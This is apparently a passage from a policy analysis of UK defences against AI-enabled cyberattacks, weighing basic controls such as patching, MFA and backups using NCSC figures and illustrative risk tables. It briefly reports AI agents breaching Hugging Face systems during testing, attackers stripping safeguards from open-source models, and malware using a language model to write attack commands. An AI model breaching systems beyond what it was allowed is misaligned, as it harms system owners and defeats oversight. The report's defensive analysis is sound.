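Kendall and Jarvis recommended the same cyber hygiene against AI-enabled attacks as against any others. Events since April mostly support starting with those basics. Installing updates, closing unused services and using MFA still keep out many attackers, including those who use AI. But these measures do little about flaws that have no update yet, equipment that can no longer get updates, or an employee who believes a convincing lie. Attackers can also exploit a flaw before even a fairly prompt firm has installed the fix.

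### Why old measures can stop a faster attacker

An attacker who uses AI to search the internet still needs to find a weakness to exploit. If a letting agency has installed the update for its home-working device, an exploit for the flaw that the update fixes will fail however many times it is tried. Fixing flaws therefore remains useful however fast or cheap attacks become.

Measures that only reduce each attack's chance of success are less effective against AI-enabled attacks. If staff fall for one phishing email in 100 and receive 100 a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Training that cuts the rate to one in 1,000 lowers this chance to about 10%. If AI then lets criminals send ten times as many emails of the same quality, the chance goes back to 63%. The training is still worthwhile, because without it at least one email would almost certainly succeed.

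The NCSC also thinks defenders have a "structural advantage" (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Defenders own or operate their systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The NCSC adds that they will benefit only if they invest and adopt AI carefully. A bank with a security team can do that. A letting agency without one owns its network too, but nobody there monitors it, and the agency can't change the software it rents.

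### The incidents in the NCSC's annual review

The best British evidence for the ministers' claim comes from the NCSC's review of September 2025 to August 2026. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks that year, 337 of which needed its support, according to ITPro. Most of the successful attacks exploited known vulnerabilities, weak passwords and other login details, or people's trust. Even state-linked groups often got in through flaws that the victim could already have patched. The NCSC saw attackers using AI, but this didn't enable any new class of attack, techUK reports.

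Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways:

- the attacker exploited an application open to the internet;
- the attacker sent a phishing message;
- the attacker misused a valid account;
- the attacker exploited a remote service, such as the one the letting agency's staff use from home.

The five Cyber Essentials controls address all four to some extent, but they would not have prevented the full 88% of incidents, because an attack by a familiar route can still exploit an unknown flaw. The first group, for example, would include a break-in to a web application through a vulnerability that only the criminal knew about, as well as break-ins at firms that ignored an update for a year.

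The finding about new classes of attack also offers only limited reassurance. A gang could use AI to attack a hundred times as many firms without inventing a new kind of attack. Investigators will also miss some uses of AI, because it is often unclear whether a person or a model wrote an exploit or a fluent email. About seven of the review's twelve months came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

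The NCSC's cases aren't typical of British business either. Horne said in a June lecture that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026. About 75% of them probably involved states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). That year overlaps with the review's by nine months, so infrastructure incidents probably made up more than half of the review's 337. If anything, this strengthens the case for basic measures at smaller firms, because criminals have little reason to use a rare exploit on them when states can get into important organisations through unpatched flaws.

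### The fall in nationally significant incidents

The NCSC rated 80 of the 337 incidents as nationally significant, compared with 204 the year before. The earlier figures in this table come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed NCSC support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |
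| Other incidents that needed support | 225 | 257 | +14% |

Neither techUK nor ITPro gives a reason for the 61% fall in the worst incidents, and the figure is hard to reconcile with what Horne said during the year. In April 2026 he told a conference that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the rate had been fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate there would have been about 108 incidents in the 27 weeks from mid-October to his speech, more than the 80 for the whole year.

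The most likely explanation is that the NCSC changed how it counts incidents. It may have raised the threshold for "nationally significant", or begun to treat several related attacks as one incident. The last row of the table is consistent with a higher threshold, since less serious incidents rose while serious ones fell. But the same pattern would appear if attacks had become less severe.

A few widespread flaws may have pushed up the earlier total. Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* links at least 29 of the 2024/25 cases to major vulnerabilities in products such as Microsoft's SharePoint and devices from Ivanti and Fortinet. Even if all 29 were nationally significant, 175 others would remain. 2024/25 may also have been an unusual year, because the total for the year before was 89. Without an explanation from the NCSC, the fall is very weak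 evidence of whether basic measures are working.

### Attacks in which AI did some of the work

According to ITPro, the security company CrowdStrike has reported that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used AI agents (models that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision) to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. ITPro doesn't explain how many of these organisations the group got into, or how, so the report doesn't show whether basic measures would have been enough. But the campaign was shorter than the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows for installing an important update, so a firm that took the full 14 days could have been attacked before it installed the update.

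Ukrainian authorities found a different use of AI in LameHug, malware linked to the Russian group APT28. It used a language model to generate attack commands. Anti-malware software that looks for familiar commands may have more trouble spotting these if they differ from one victim to the next. But the malware still has to reach a computer and run there, and an ordinary user account limits what it can do whether a person or a model wrote the commands.

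ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian groups have been adapting and retraining open-source models instead of building their own. A group that runs a model on its own computers can remove the safeguards, so businesses can't count on AI companies to block such attackers.

Some attacks may have no criminal behind them. Ingham noted in *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (2026) that AI agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The Cabinet Office warned in October that a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

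### Tests on networks without defenders

AISI's tests show what models can do to a network, but provide much less evidence about which defences would stop the models. The networks Mythos attacked had no active defenders, and AISI didn't measure how much the basic controls it later recommended would slow the model down.

AISI could measure this directly by having the same model attack three otherwise identical networks: one without the five Cyber Essentials controls, one with them, and one with the controls where people also watch the logs and respond. If the controls stopped most attempts, that would support the ministers' claim far better than any figure they have used so far. If the controls only slowed the model a little, businesses would know that they need to spend more on detecting intruders.

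In October the Cabinet Office said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with AI developers and the US government, so new results may come soon.

### Flaws with no update and exploits that arrive early

Updates can't protect a firm from a flaw that hasn't been fixed yet. How often this matters depends on whether attackers or defenders find the flaw first, and AI helps both of them search. Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. According to Martin, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Attackers could have used any of those flaws if they had found it before the fix came out.

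So far, experts have not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers may not have caught up yet, or they may still have enough old flaws to use. Most of the new discoveries may also be of little use to criminals.

Once a fix exists, the danger depends on whether the firm installs it before an attacker has an exploit. The next table gives illustrative figures for the chance of a break-in through one flaw. They assume a 2% chance of a break-in on each day when an exploit exists and the firm hasn't installed the fix.

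| Exploit appears | Update installed after 14 days | After 7 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days after the fix | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 days after the fix | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 days after the fix | 22% | 10% | 0% |
| On the same day | 25% | 13% | 2% |

A firm that always takes 14 days to install updates is safe if exploits take 20 days to appear. If exploits appear in two days, the firm runs a serious risk while still meeting the requirements of its certificate. Installing updates within a day removes nearly all of that risk, so faster attackers are a reason to install the same updates sooner.

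In a recent case reported by ITPro, organisations rushed to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. About a week later, the US cyber security agency, CISA, was urging federal agencies to patch after observers had seen exploits. One case can't establish how quickly exploits usually appear, but it shows that 14 days can be too long for a system open to the internet.

The number of flaws matters as well as the speed. Suppose a firm always installs urgent updates a little late, and so runs a 1% risk of a break-in with each one. With four updates a month, the chance of at least one break-in over a year is 38%. With 20 a month, it is 91%. But if attackers only have time to use the same number of flaws as before, the risk per update falls to about 0.2% and the yearly chance stays at 38%. The November evidence looks more like this last case, since many more flaws were discovered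 without a matching rise in exploitation. The yearly chance could still rise with the number of flaws if AI makes writing and using exploits as easy as finding flaws.

### The cost of updating in a hurry

Some updates are faulty, so installing them sooner also carries a risk. If a factory loses £50,000 for each day its production stops, and one update in 200 stops it for a day, each update costs the factory £250 on average. Waiting a week to learn from other customers' problems would avoid most of that cost, perhaps £200. But an attacker may use the flaw that the update fixes in the meantime, and if a break-in stopped production for ten days, the factory would lose £500,000.

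| | Device open to the internet | Isolated production computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from waiting a week | £200 | £200 |
| Chance of a break-in through the flaw that week | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Average cost of that risk | £500 | £50 |
| Better choice | Install at once | Wait or test first |

These invented figures support the NCSC's advice to update internet-facing systems first. If AI raised the chance of a break-in fivefold, waiting would cost £250 even for the isolated computer, and installing the update at once would become the better choice there too.

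The factory can also reduce the cost of updating quickly. If it can undo a faulty update within one hour of an eight-hour working day, the average cost of faulty updates drops from £250 to about £31, so it gains little by waiting. To do this, it needs a recent backup and someone who has practised restoring it. A firm can also install an update on one computer in the morning and on the rest in the afternoon, which catches some obvious faults but delays the remaining updates by a few hours.

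### Deception and old equipment

Phishing was the most disruptive kind of breach or attack for 69% of the victims in DSIT's latest survey, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. Technical controls can block a harmful attachment or make a stolen password less useful, but they can't detect that a polite, accurate email about next month's rent comes from a criminal, especially if it is sent from a real account. An AI model with access to an office manager's old messages could copy the manager's style and include accurate details, such as a tenant's broken boiler.

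There was little sign of this in the figures by the end of 2025. The share of businesses that reported impersonation had fallen from 17% in 2023 to 12%. But businesses would also fail to notice more impersonation if the deception were better.

Checking an email by phoning a known number works just as well when AI wrote the email, because the criminal doesn't control the other end of the line. Calling the number in the email is useless, and recognising a colleague's voice on an incoming call is no longer good proof of who is speaking.

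Even careful staff can't prevent every attack. The NCSC has issued an alert about a "zero-click" phishing campaign, which doesn't require the recipient to click on anything, ITPro reported. It linked the techniques to Russian hackers, who had tested them on organisations in Ukraine.

Old equipment that no longer gets updates collects known flaws for as long as it stays in use, and AI makes it easier to search for such machines. But an attacker still has to be able to reach them. The suspected attacks on supermarkets in autumn 2026 affected more than 40 stores in seven European countries, and experts warned that thousands of similar systems were still exposed to the internet. A firewall keeps strangers from connecting directly to a refrigeration controller, though it doesn't fix the controller's flaws.

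### How far each measure helps

The table shows whether the main measures from the ministers' letter, along with backups, address each of these four problems. "Partly" means a measure makes an attack less likely or less harmful but leaves a serious gap.

| Measure | No update exists | Exploit arrives within days | Convincing deception | Equipment too old to update | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
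| Updates within 14 days | Does not help | Partly | Does not help | Does not help | The attacker may be faster |
| Firewalls and fewer open services | Partly | Partly | Does not help | Helps | Some services have to stay open |
| MFA | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | An exploit may bypass the login |
| Accounts with few powers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | The intruder keeps whatever access the user has |
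| Malware protection | Partly | Partly | Partly | Does not help if it no longer runs there | Some attacks need no malware |
| Disconnected, tested backup | Partly | Partly | Does not help | Partly | It can't bring back stolen money or secrets |
| Rehearsed plan with payment checks | Partly | Partly | Helps | Partly | It mostly limits damage after a break-in |
| Early Warning | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | It depends on what outsiders can see |

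Only two entries are marked simply "helps": cutting old equipment off from the internet and making staff confirm new bank details by phone. Both cost very little, but neither payment checks nor backups are part of Cyber Essentials.

Several partial measures can together provide strong protection. If four measures each stopped half of all attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 16 would get past them all. In practice, they tend to fail together. For example, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account may be able to switch off the malware protection, create new logins and delete any backup that is still connected.

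### How the official wording changed

By May 2026, ministers said that traditional protections alone were no longer enough. DSIT cited AISI's research on Mythos and GPT-5.5 and told organisations to invest in systems that could limit the impact of a breach. The same announcement asked businesses to sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge, but the pledge's three actions were already familiar, so the government's stronger warning came with no new request for most businesses.

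In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called a major AI-powered cyberattack on the UK "inevitable", according to Ingham. If he is right, firms need to plan for recovery as well as prevention. Ingham also cites a survey of 250 UK heads of information security by Absolute Security, a security company, which found that 42% of organisations had no formal strategy for cyber resilience. Absolute Security has a commercial interest in the result, but the real share may be higher, since most small firms have no head of information security to ask.

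Horne stated the new position most clearly in November, when, according to ITPro, he said that Cyber Essentials should be the starting point for cyber security and not the end goal, and that organisations should do more according to their size, complexity and risk. The NCSC still maintained that existing tools and standards had been shown to work against both AI-powered and conventional attacks. These views are compatible, because a control can stop many AI-enabled attacks and still leave the gaps in the table.

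The ministers were right about what most businesses should do first, but their letter should have been clearer about what those measures can't do. It recommended that all businesses rehearse for an attack and that large organisations use the Cyber Assessment Framework, so it never presented Cyber Essentials as a complete defence. But a director who read that ordinary security measures were the right response could easily have concluded that a Cyber Essentials certificate was enough.

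Most firms don't have the certificate, so whether it is described as enough or only a beginning makes little practical difference to them yet. techUK reports that the number of certificates grew by almost 20% in a year, but only about 3% of businesses with employees have one. Telling the rest that the certificate is only a beginning could persuade some to do more, or convince others that it isn't worth starting.

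In its review, the NCSC asks boards to look for measurable improvement, not just the existence of policies. Cynthia Overby of Rocket Software similarly argued in Professional Security (2026) that organisations should be able to prove that their controls work and that they can keep operating after something goes wrong. The letting agency could do this by checking once a month how many days its last few updates took to install, and by restoring one file from the backup.

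### Measures beyond the basics, and who can afford them

**Limiting the spread of a breach.** Once inside a network, attackers usually try to move from the first machine to more valuable ones. Trevor Dearing of Illumio, which sells technology to prevent this, told ITPro that most attacks still rely on stolen credentials and this sideways movement. A firm can divide its network into parts and allow only the connections it needs between them. For example, the letting agency's home-working device could be allowed to reach only the program that staff use. An attacker who exploited an unknown flaw in the device would then reach that program but not the folder of passports.

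The agency could probably afford this, because it needs perhaps a day of the IT contractor's time. The work is much harder in a company with thousands of machines, because somebody has to find out which connections the business depends on before blocking the rest. Large companies can pay for it but may need years to do it, and very small ones may have hardly any equipment to divide.

Horne blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", in which organisations kept outdated systems and put off upgrades to save money. The government has the same problem. In its January 2026 plan, it put old systems at around 28% of its technology, according to techUK. If departments with large budgets can't replace everything quickly, a small manufacturer with one expensive machine is unlikely to manage it either.

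Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that when firms can't safely patch equipment, they should separate it from other systems, restrict access to it with firewalls and monitor it for unusual activity. The first two measures are usually much cheaper than a new machine. Monitoring costs more because somebody has to check the alerts.

In May, DSIT urged chief executives to adopt innovations such as memory-safe systems. Many serious vulnerabilities let an attacker make a program read or change memory it should not touch. Memory-safe programming languages and hardware are designed to prevent these errors, including ones nobody has discovered yet. They offer little protection against stolen passwords or mistakes in a program's logic.

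A large company can demand such products from its suppliers, but the letting agency can't. Software makers might do more if they had to pay for the consequences of insecure products. The government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to techUK. Customers would probably bear some of the cost through higher prices, but the makers can fix a flaw once for everybody.

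An attack at machine speed could be over before anyone at the letting agency reads an email. Automated systems can cut off a suspicious laptop within seconds, at any hour. The government has put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. According to Martin, the NCSC will supply the platform and information about threats, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents that work inside organisations.

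The government has more experience using AI to find flaws. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot, then expanded to live government systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. Two government pilots have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. This work is useful, but neither source shows how many of them an attacker could have used. A new £70 million centre is meant to extend the search to critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

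Mistakes by automated defences can also be expensive. Wrongly disconnecting one laptop loses an employee a morning, but wrongly shutting down the kitchen wholesaler's order system loses the firm £10,000 a day. Businesses should therefore start by automating actions that do little harm when wrong, and let a person decide on the others. That person has to be reachable at night, which is another cost that small firms struggle to afford.

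The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence. Those with old technology and little money could fall behind and become more attractive targets, as techUK reports. Criminals would then have another reason to turn to small firms, besides the falling costs that Carlini and colleagues described.

Public money can directly close only a little of that gap. The £60 million for Cyber Shield is about £43 for each of the 1.4 million British businesses with employees, less than the discounted price of a Cyber Essentials certificate. The money could help more businesses if providers built the new defences into the email, internet and antivirus services that small firms already buy, because one provider can protect thousands of customers.
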